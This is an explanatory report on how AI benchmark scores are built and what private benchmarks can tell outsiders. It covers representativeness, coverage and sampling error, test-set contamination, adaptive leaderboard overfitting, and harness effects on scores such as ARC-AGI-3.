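# What private AI benchmark scores can tell outsiders

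## How a benchmark score is made and which parts can be kept private

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that people use to measure what an AI model can do and compare it with others. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions about science or law. In others, the model repairs software, solves puzzles or matches photographs of faces. The result is usually a single number, often the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers quote these numbers when they launch a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and the US government has set out to build its own benchmark to decide which models need special handling.

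The classic benchmarks were public. Anyone could download GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks) or MMLU (an exam-style test across dozens of academic subjects) and rerun the test to check a developer's result. A growing number of benchmarks are private, which means their makers withhold the items (the individual tasks or questions, with their answer keys or scoring rules). Secrecy makes a score harder to inflate, but it also gives outsiders less evidence for judging that score. An outsider here is anyone who must judge a score without seeing the items, such as a buyer, a researcher, a rival developer or a legislator.

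### From a domain to a number

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a draft guide to benchmark testing called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. This division suits a tester who uses an existing benchmark, but the people who created that benchmark have already made many of the choices that shape a score.

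The ARC-AGI puzzles are a useful example because the nonprofit behind them, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes its testing rules in *ARC Prize Verified*. The foundation began with a domain, the range of tasks that a score should tell people something about. This domain is very wide, because the foundation wants to know whether a system can learn and adapt to problems it has not seen before. The test items are much narrower. In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People wrote these puzzles by hand. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 400 public training tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

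The foundation then runs the model. For each new model, it writes a configuration file with the model's name, its reasoning level (roughly, how much work it may do before answering) and a limit on the amount of text. By default the model gets no tools. It cannot run code, and it cannot search the web, partly because a search could leak the hidden puzzles. The foundation runs the test once rather than averaging repeated runs, and will not spend more than $10,000 on a run. These choices are reasonable, but another tester could reasonably make different ones. A model that can write and run a short program to check its guess takes a somewhat different test, even with the same puzzles.

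ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, tests a model on small interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation may report two results for the same model, each using a different harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and manages its memory. The standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses the developer's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning between steps and compressing long histories. The foundation labels the two results separately because it thinks they answer different questions. A reference to a model's ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

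Smaller choices also affect the score. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites earlier research in which reordering the worked examples in a prompt swung a model's performance. The paper adds that each team usually runs its own testing software with its own settings, so a gap between two published scores may come from the testing rather than the models.

Grading is easy for grid puzzles, since the model's grid either matches the key or it doesn't. It is harder when the model has to do a piece of work, and grading mistakes can be large. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* examines tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It reports that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, and that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, checked the repairs with too few test cases. It estimates that such flaws can cause errors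 of up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 30% could be reported as 60%. Wrong answer keys do similar damage. Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned-up version of GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made equally many errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned-up version.

The last step is averaging. This is simple for a set of 120 puzzles, where each one is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point. When a benchmark mixes different kinds of items, the method of averaging can change the score considerably. For example, if a benchmark has 900 coding items and 100 legal ones, a model that gets 80% of the coding items and 20% of the legal items right scores 74% averaged over items, but 50% averaged over the two subjects. Both figures are correct, but a headline will normally include only one.

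### Content and design

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, so a published test is likely to end up in the training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers instead of working them out. Contamination is hard to detect after training, so many testers keep their items private.

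Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, split a benchmark into content, which they recommend keeping secret, and design, which they recommend publishing. Content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the procedure for combining grades into one score. Design is the statement of what the test measures (called its construct in psychological testing) and the evidence that scores reflect that ability.

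Testers can also hide only part of the content. GAIA, a benchmark of more than 450 questions for AI assistants that use tools, has a test set whose answers and metadata are private, according to the *GAIA Leaderboard*. Outsiders can still read the questions and judge what they require, whereas most private benchmarks reveal much less.

The line between content and design is not always clear. Truong and colleagues place the scoring rule under content, which they want private, but they also list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should disclose. A reader who doesn't know whether a half-finished task earns half credit cannot interpret a percentage, even if the test's purpose is clear. The sensible reading is probably that testers should publish the type of rule, such as exact match or a human grader's rating, and keep the specific keys and thresholds private. The scheme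 also doesn't clearly classify run settings, though in discussing HELM, Truong and colleagues treat documented prompt formats as part of an open design.

They place several existing tests on these two axes. Four of them, with the positions simplified, look like this:

| | Design mostly private | Design mostly public |
|---|---|---|
| **Content public** | none of the four | HELM |
| **Content private** | SEAL | NIST's face recognition tests; Chatbot Arena, with reservations |

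HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is at the most open end of the range. It documents 42 scenarios and seven types of measurement, and publishes the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts. This lets anyone audit a HELM score, but it also lets any developer's web crawler pick up the test items. The exception is the medical version, which withholds some items to protect patients' confidentiality.

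Scale AI, a company that labels data and evaluates models, runs the SEAL leaderboards and sits at the opposite corner. It discloses neither the datasets nor the scoring thresholds, and it blocks models that may already have seen the prompts. Truong and colleagues waver over how private SEAL's design is. Their map shows full privatization, while their case study praises Scale for sharing its methodology and for using experts to write and review the items. The harsher placement seems closer to the truth for an outsider. Scale names broad categories such as coding and math, but a category name doesn't reveal which sorts of coding are in the test or in what proportions. (Scale also sells training data to model developers, which is a separate reason to want more detail.)

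Chatbot Arena fits the scheme badly. Visitors to the site type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Truong and colleagues call the content private because new prompts arrive all the time and nobody can study them beforehand. Yet they also report that the site releases all its prompts, responses and votes. The rating formula, which counts as content under their definition, is also public and fixed. "Unpredictable" would be a better word than "private" here. They rate the design as moderately open because the logs and ranking method are public. Even that rating may be too high, since a public record of votes isn't evidence about which ability the votes measure.

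NIST's face recognition tests come closest to keeping the content hidden while making the design public. Most of the literature calls them the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* lists them under newer names, as one program for identity verification and another for the analysis of face images. NIST was already measuring performance on images that developers had not seen in 2006. It publishes its protocols and uses standard error rates, such as how often a system takes two different people for the same person, and it has reported how errors vary between demographic groups. Readers who have never seen the photographs can interpret such an error rate, although it still depends on whether the photographs were passport portraits or blurry stills from a security camera. Because outsiders get only a limited view of such specifics, Truong and colleagues rate the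 design as moderately public. They concede that no benchmark they studied fully meets their ideal, and they look to the SAT, the US college admissions test, for a working model.

### Four kinds of withholding

In ordinary use the word "private" covers at least four practices. They carry different risks, and a tester can combine them.

A tester can keep the test items private and publish the scores. NIST (2026) set up its AI Technology Evaluation program this way in July. Outside organizations contribute datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on the hidden data in a closed environment. NIST says the aim is to rule out contamination. The public leaderboard will list the dataset, the task, the model's name, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. The program is still small, and began with three tests and results from one model.

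Testing a commercial model through its API, the online interface customers use, requires sending the hidden questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could log them and later train on them. ARC-AGI's main leaderboard works this way, so the ARC Prize Foundation calls its question set "semi-private". The foundation requires developers to agree to retain no data and releases a new version of the test about once a year, but it acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. It uses a separate private set for its prize competition and does not send that set to commercial APIs. Outsiders can't tell which of these arrangements a benchmark uses just because it is described as "private".

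When a benchmark's design is hidden, outsiders don't know in any detail what the test is meant to measure or why anyone should believe that it does so. The clearest current example comes from the US government. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The public knows that the process covers cyber capabilities, but very little else about it. The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to such models. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not released it when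 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By early November, officials had declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good security reasons for classifying a test of hacking ability, but its results are still hard to interpret from outside.

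A tester can also withhold a score, even when anyone can read the test's items. The ARC Prize Foundation tests some models before their release and commits to publishing those scores no later than 30 days after the model comes out. As worded, this commitment sets no deadline for a model that is never released. Cruz and Aji report from earlier research that developers tried as many as 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before making one public. Anyone could read the site's prompts and rating formula but still not know how many variants a developer had tried before the published rating.

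Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 62% on a test of legal work that nobody outside the testing organization may read. If the announcement is honest, the model earned 62% of the available credit on some set of items, under some settings, according to somebody's grading. A law firm wants to know how well the model would do the firm's own work, and it has to judge what it can learn about that from the score without reading the test.

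## What it means for a benchmark to be representative

The firm can learn something from the 62% if the hidden tasks resemble its own work and the tested system resembles the one it would buy. People usually express the first condition by saying a benchmark should be "representative". Statisticians were arguing about what that word means long before anyone tested a language model, and a benchmark can be representative in some senses but not others.

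### Senses of a representative sample

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how people used the phrase "representative sample" in and outside scientific writing, and found six uses. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes these uses and applies them to machine learning.

The word "representative" is least informative when it is used as praise without evidence, because any benchmark can be described that way. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found an example in the documentation of a dataset of time-sensitive questions. Its makers took the questions from long Wikipedia passages and called the result "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

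A more demanding idea is the miniature, a sample that contains every group in its true proportion. If 60% of a software team's tasks are bug fixes, then 60% of the items in a miniature benchmark are too. No sample can be a miniature in every respect, because the proportions would have to match for every variable and every combination of variables, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. A benchmark's makers can match a few traits that matter, such as the type of task and the programming language, if they know the proportions in the real work. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not another.

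Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare a looser standard to Noah's Ark, where the sample must contain every relevant kind of thing, in any proportions. Kruskal and Mosteller called this "coverage", though for benchmarks the word needs a stricter meaning that includes the shares of the different tasks as well as the kinds. The ark is the easiest of the serious standards to meet, and dataset makers often appeal to it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets in a 2021 conference track, and 61% described their data in these terms, while 14% described a miniature (a paper could do both). But a benchmark score is normally an average, which depends on proportions, so a benchmark that includes every kind of task can still give a misleading score if their shares are wrong.

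"Representative" can also mean that the selection did not favor some members of the population over others. The usual way to achieve this is random selection, which requires a list or record of the population to draw from. A tester could draw tasks from a hospital's patient records or a company's log of support requests, but nobody has a list of all the problems that call for reasoning.

A representative example is sometimes just a typical one, as the sample question in a benchmark's announcement often is. It helps readers picture the test, but a single example can't support a percentage because it doesn't show how the tasks vary.

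Kruskal and Mosteller preferred to treat the phrase as a placeholder, to be used only when a description of the sampling method follows. The makers of any benchmark, even a private one, can describe how they chose the items without revealing them. Chasalow and Levy trace a similar idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the term to the sampling method instead of the sample. Under Neyman's approach, a researcher may deliberately sample a small group more heavily than others, as long as the researcher knows each member's chance of selection and corrects for it with weights.

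### Content validity and the domain

Psychologists faced the same problem in testing people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe content validity, the degree to which a test's items represent its domain. The tester defines a "universe of items", then samples systematically within it. This is easy for a spelling test. If a school expects its pupils to know 2,000 words, a teacher can draw 50 at random and estimate from the results how many of the 2,000 a pupil can spell.

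The method works only if people accept the universe as a definition of what the test measures. The school's word list meets this condition because the teacher only wants to find out whether pupils know those words. For "anxiety" or "reasoning", there may be no list that everyone would accept and no single outcome to check the scores against. Cronbach and Meehl say that testers then need construct validity, a wider argument from many kinds of evidence that the score reflects the intended quality. A benchmark of "intelligence" needs that wider argument, while a benchmark of bug fixes from a company's own records can rely largely on content validity.

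A 1982 study checked the content validity of the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, by comparing its items with the nine criteria for depression in the diagnostic manual of the time. The questionnaire captured six criteria well and two only in part, and it had nothing on agitation. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), who describe the study in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, suggest a similar check for medical AI, which would compare the medical concepts in a benchmark with how often those concepts appear in real patient records. But 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models tested the models on public benchmarks made from medical exams.

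An exam-based benchmark can still be useful. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) follows current professional testing standards in treating validity as a property of an interpretation of scores rather than of the test itself. The same result might be good evidence that a model knows what a medical student should know, but weak evidence that it can help on a hospital ward.

A little algebra makes the idea of representing a domain more exact. Divide the domain into types of task, and let wₖ be the share of type k, so that the shares add up to 1. Let pₖ be the model's success rate on tasks of type k. The model's performance on the whole domain is then

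P = Σ wₖpₖ

where Σ means adding up over all the types. The benchmark has its own shares, vₖ. With an unlimited number of items its score would settle at Σ vₖpₖ, and the difference between that figure and P is

coverage error = Σ (vₖ − wₖ)pₖ

A real benchmark has a limited number of items, so its score also varies by chance with which items are included. This variation, called sampling error, shrinks as the tester adds items, but coverage error stays the same if the new items come in the same proportions as the old ones.

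The textbook *Bit by Bit* illustrates this distinction with the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine wanted to know about voters in general, but it took its 10 million names mainly from telephone directories and car registration records, when many poorer voters had neither a telephone nor a car. It predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won in a landslide. A low response rate also hurt the poll, but another 10 million names from the same lists wouldn't have made the sample representative.

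### How the wrong shares can reverse a ranking

Suppose a software company is choosing between two models. Its work consists of bug fixes, new features and migrations (moving a program to a new framework or database). The company doesn't know the success rates in the table below, so it looks up a benchmark with the same three types of task, but in different proportions.

| | Share of the company's tasks | Share of the benchmark | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
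|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 60% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| New features | 30% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Migrations | 10% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| **Average with the company's shares** | | | **68%** | **65%** |
| **Average with the benchmark's shares** | | | **42%** | **58%** |

Model A is slightly better for this company, with a score of 68% (0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20). But it trails by 16 points on the benchmark, which contains relatively few bug fixes, A's one strength. This coverage error lowers A's score by 26 points and B's by only 7.

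The company can't detect the problem from an error bar. If the benchmark has 200 items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or about 3.5 points, for either model. The usual 95% range is about 35 to 49 for A and 51 to 65 for B. These ranges don't overlap, so the company would conclude with some confidence that B is better. With 20,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about a third of a point, and the company would be even more confident in this wrong conclusion.

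In *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff record an old complaint that statisticians emphasize sampling error so much that people neglect other kinds of error, which are often more important. Benchmark reports are open to the same complaint. A tester can calculate a standard error from the scores alone, but needs to know something about the outside world to estimate coverage error.

Because of sampling error, even a benchmark with exactly the company's proportions could not reliably detect A's real lead of three points with 200 items. The lead would reach two standard errors at roughly 2,000 items, if the chance errors in the two scores are independent. But a small benchmark with the right proportions would at least leave the company unsure which model was better, which would be appropriate here.

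Modest changes in the mix of tasks can also reverse the ranking. If new features stay three times as common as migrations, A loses its lead once bug fixes drop below about 53% of the total. The mix would not affect the order if one model had beaten the other on all three types of task.

It is also reasonable to include so many migrations. They are rare in the company's work, so a 200-item miniature of it would contain only about 20, too few to measure precisely how well a model handles them. Under Neyman's approach, the tester keeps the extra migrations, publishes the success rate for each type of task, and lets the company apply its own weights, which brings the expected scores back to 68% and 65%. An outsider who gets only the headline number can't make this correction. Reweighting makes the standard error for B somewhat larger, about 4.7 points, because 40 bug fixes now carry 60% of the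 weight.

The table measures each type of work's share by number of tasks, but shares can also be measured by working time. Suppose a bug fix takes a programmer one hour, a new feature three hours and a migration ten. Bug fixes then make up only 24% of the working time, new features 36% and migrations 40%, which is close to the benchmark's shares. Weighted by time, B wins by 58% to 44%. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for a company that wants to save programmers' hours, but not for one that wants to close as many tickets as possible. Choosing whether to count tasks or hours is part of defining the domain, and until a tester does so, the meaning of the score is not fully specified.

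### How benchmark makers choose their items

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers sample this carefully. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers accepted 445 of those and answered 21 questions about each.

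Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever dataset was readily available. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling (dividing the domain into types and drawing at random within each). The 27.0% figure comes from the paper's recommendations and may be too low. According to the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would make the total 39.3%.

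The paper illustrates the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that uses AIME questions has the same easy numbers, so its score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger ones. This error is harder to correct than the one in the software example, where the success rate for each type of task was right and only the shares were wrong. Reweighting won't fix the AIME score, because the success rate itself was measured on problems with unusually easy numbers.

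The low figure for random sampling is less worrying than it looks, because 55.2% of the benchmarks made at least some use of targeted sampling, in which the makers define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from across it. This is a sensible way to cover that range, and it may be the only way to include tasks that are rare but important. But the makers decide how much of each kind of task to include, so the average score depends on their judgment. It is more worrying that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

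These percentages are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which would include many of the private benchmarks that buyers see in launch announcements.

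### Whether the tested system is the one people use

The success rates in the formula are for a whole system, including the model, harness, tools, instructions and reasoning level. A benchmark could match a company's work perfectly and still be misleading if the company uses the model in a different setup.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games, but only with what Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls a special test setup, adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

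Something similar had happened in September with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9%. Constantin (2026) reported both figures in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That headline goes a little too far, because a harness can't solve the games without a capable model, and the score reflects both.

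Which of the two results is more representative depends on what the reader wants to know. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, but the better guide to a customer's experience depends on the customer. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra through ChatGPT Work, its coding product Codex and the API, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If one of those products manages the model's memory much as the adapted setup does, the higher score may be a fair guide to that product. A programmer who connects the API to a simple homemade loop should probably expect something closer to the lower score. Other companies put the model inside their own systems. The September announcement quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who were building GPT-6 Astra into Devin's harness on launch day. Devin's users can't learn very much about that combination from either ARC-AGI-3 score.

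A test can also make a model look worse than the product. ARC Prize gives models no tools by default, whereas many products let them search the web and run code. The wording of a request can matter too. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is extreme, and newer models may be steadier, since the studies were published in 2024 and 2025. Still, a benchmark with one carefully worded prompt doesn't sample the many ways customers will phrase the same request.

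Publishing the setup alongside the score reveals none of the benchmark's items and lets a buyer compare the tested system with the one on offer. However, a developer may later change its product's harness without renaming the model.

### The objection about general ability

The discussion so far assumes that a benchmark has a domain and that someone could in principle work out each task's share of it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that this assumption fails when the domain is general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. They argue that a benchmark can no more represent general ability than a museum can hold everything, because any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together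 for particular purposes. Yet they say researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. They add that benchmark makers tend to choose tasks for convenience, though one would expect them to use some theory of the ability.

A finite benchmark can represent a much larger domain, just as a poll of 1,000 people can represent millions of voters quite well. Even an endless domain can be sampled if there is a rule for drawing from it. A tester can generate pairs of ten-digit numbers at random and learn a good deal about how reliably a model multiplies. General ability has no such rule, because nobody can list the types of task it includes or say what share each type makes up. P therefore has no definite value for a benchmark to estimate, and adding more items or keeping them secret doesn't change that.

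To get around this, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that the tester start with a theory of the ability and then build the benchmark. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, maps how an ability relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben takes reasoning as the example and uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. This theory treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence, working through a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. The tester makes a benchmark for each task, combines the scores using the theory's weights, and then checks whether the combined score relates to scores for other abilities, such as working memory, as the theory predicts.

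The weights in the formula now come from a theory instead of a count of what people do at work. This gives P a definite meaning again, but the score supports a narrower claim. It measures reasoning as one theory defines it, and a tester with a different theory would be measuring something else. Raji and colleagues could accept much of this, since they criticized the lack of a theory behind the choice of tasks. They could still reasonably object to calling the result a measure of general intelligence.

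The reply's weak point is that the theory describes people. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a short test can stand in for a wide range of mental work. Language models may not follow the same pattern. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory would not predict. Either the benchmark or the theory could then be at fault, and Freiesleben concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell which. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems reasonable for now, but a tester who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that the theory doesn't fit the models.

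ARC-AGI is an intermediate case. The ARC Prize Foundation says it wants to measure learning to solve unfamiliar problems, but a set of grid puzzles or small games gives no basis for deciding how much they should count relative to other kinds of learning, such as picking up a language or a trade.

A buyer with a narrower question can avoid most of this dispute. The law firm can describe its own domain without a theory of intelligence. It can use last year's timesheets to weight contracts, research and court filings by the hours its lawyers spent on each.

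## What keeping the tasks secret protects against

Secrecy can protect one part of the formula, the success rate on each type of task. A developer can raise those rates on the benchmark without raising them in the wider domain, by training the model on the benchmark's items or by testing many versions and keeping whatever scores well. A hidden test guards against both, but much better against the first. Secrecy can't correct the other part, the share of each type of task, so a hidden legal test can still have too many court filings for the law firm's purposes.

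### Training on the items

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination affects scores by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Scores stayed close to those of clean models up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

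The gain came from recalling the problems. When the researchers reworded them, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, like that of the clean models.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to commercial models. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies made up roughly 20% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. In a training run of 4 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0035%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text reduces the advantage from contamination, and does so more readily in the larger models they trained this way. Greater size can therefore either strengthen or weaken the effect of contamination, and an experiment that stops at 344 million parameters can't settle which tendency is stronger in a model thousands of times larger. These small models also couldn't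 solve new competition problems, so the experiment doesn't show how contamination affects a model that can.

A team at the French research institute Inria tried something similar with larger models. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models, some of which were deliberately trained on benchmark test sets in their last stage of training. The contaminated version with 24 billion parameters scored about 80% on MMLU, against 52% for the version without this added data. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 52% to 65%. Scores also rose on some tests that the team had left out of the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 17 points on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, but barely changed on a test about choosing the endings of stories. Contamination may therefore teach a more capable model something besides the answers, perhaps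 because MMLU also has medical questions.

Test items can also get into training data without anyone cheating. Godey and colleagues searched for MMLU's questions in the public training data of the model OLMo-2 and found exact matches for 24% of them, compared with 1% for its predecessor. They suspect that the increase comes from the filters developers use to pick out high-quality web pages. When they hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents, the filter used for OLMo-2's data ranked every question from MMLU and GSM8K in its top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

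The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored about 6 points higher on the questions that matched its training data than on the rest, but it is hard to tell how much the overlap helped. Models trained on other data showed similar gaps. Their training data may also have included those questions, or the questions may just be easier.

The Inria team chose not to remove leaked questions from its own data, partly because it expected to be compared with rivals that hadn't cleaned theirs thoroughly. Developers don't face this dilemma with a hidden test, as long as it stays hidden.

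### Tuning to a test through repeated attempts

A developer can also fit a model to a test without seeing a single question, because every score carries a little information about the answers. To see how much damage this can do, suppose a hidden test has 200 items drawn at random from its domain, and a developer submits one finished model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the score is likely to be from the model's true success rate:

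P(|score − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of items and ε is the gap. If the right-hand side is 5% and n is 200, ε is 9.6 points. This margin is wider than the usual standard error gives, about seven points, because the inequality holds for any true rate and doesn't rely on an approximation.

Now suppose the developer picks k models in advance, submits them all and announces the best score. The chance that at least one score goes astray is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so the right-hand side becomes 2k exp(−2nε²), and the margin is

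ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

For a thousand models, the margin is 16.3 points. It grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm, so even a million models would raise it only to about 21 points. But chance can still raise the top score a lot. If a thousand models all had a true rate of 50% and their chance errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 61%.

This bound holds only if the developer chooses all the models before seeing any scores, but real developers look at each result before deciding what to try next. In *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. In one version, the 200 items are yes/no questions and the developer submits programs that answer at random. Each program scores close to 50%. The developer keeps the answers of every program that scored above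 50%, reverses the answers of every program that scored below, and takes the majority vote on each item. Each set of answers in the vote is right on about 53% of the test's items, and these small advantages add up. The combined program scores about 71% on the test after 100 submissions and about 96% after 1,000, though it would still score about 50% on new questions.

No serious developer would submit random programs, but ordinary tuning can follow the same pattern. An engineer changes the model's instructions, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. Some of these changes improve performance across the whole domain, while others happen to help only on the 200 items.

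Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the developer learns. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by at least a fixed margin, such as three points. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This defeats the voting attack because nearly every random program gets the same reported score, so the developer can't tell which ones did slightly better than average. With a three-point margin, the reported score can rise at most 33 times, however many models the developer submits.

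Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard's error then stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the developer adapts to every reply. This bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, but it is small only when the test is large. Ignoring the constant, it is about 6 points for a thousand submissions on a test of 100,000 items. With the same number of submissions on a 200-item test, it is about 39 points, too large to be a useful guarantee.

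Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, has a simpler defense. Truong and colleagues explain that contestants get feedback on one set of items during the competition, and a separate hidden set decides the final ranking. A private AI benchmark could do the same. If it doesn't, an outsider needs to know how many attempts a developer had and what the developer saw after each one, as well as whether the items were secret.

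### Writing new items for an old test

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of both threats by writing new items for a public test and comparing scores on the new and original items. Two studies did this for language models in 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but the methods are still useful.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none. Even the models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

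Contamination seems to explain only part of these gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems (a sign that they had seen it) tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfit models, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or chose the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark. A developer could also train on problems similar to those in a hidden test if a few examples were published.

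A lower score on fresh items may also just mean that the items are harder. The best-known case is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and they concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Researchers had been tuning their systems to the old test set for years, but if overfitting had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned systems should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and those that did better on the old photographs tended to lose less on the new ones. The drop disappeared when Recht and colleagues used photographs whose labels people had agreed on most readily.

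Anyone who blames contamination for a gap therefore has to show that the old and new items match. Zhang and colleagues asked their writers for problems with the same distribution of solution steps as GSM8K, then discarded some so that the answers were of similar size. Nineteen people who hadn't written any of the problems tried to spot the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old can solve very few of the problems in either set.

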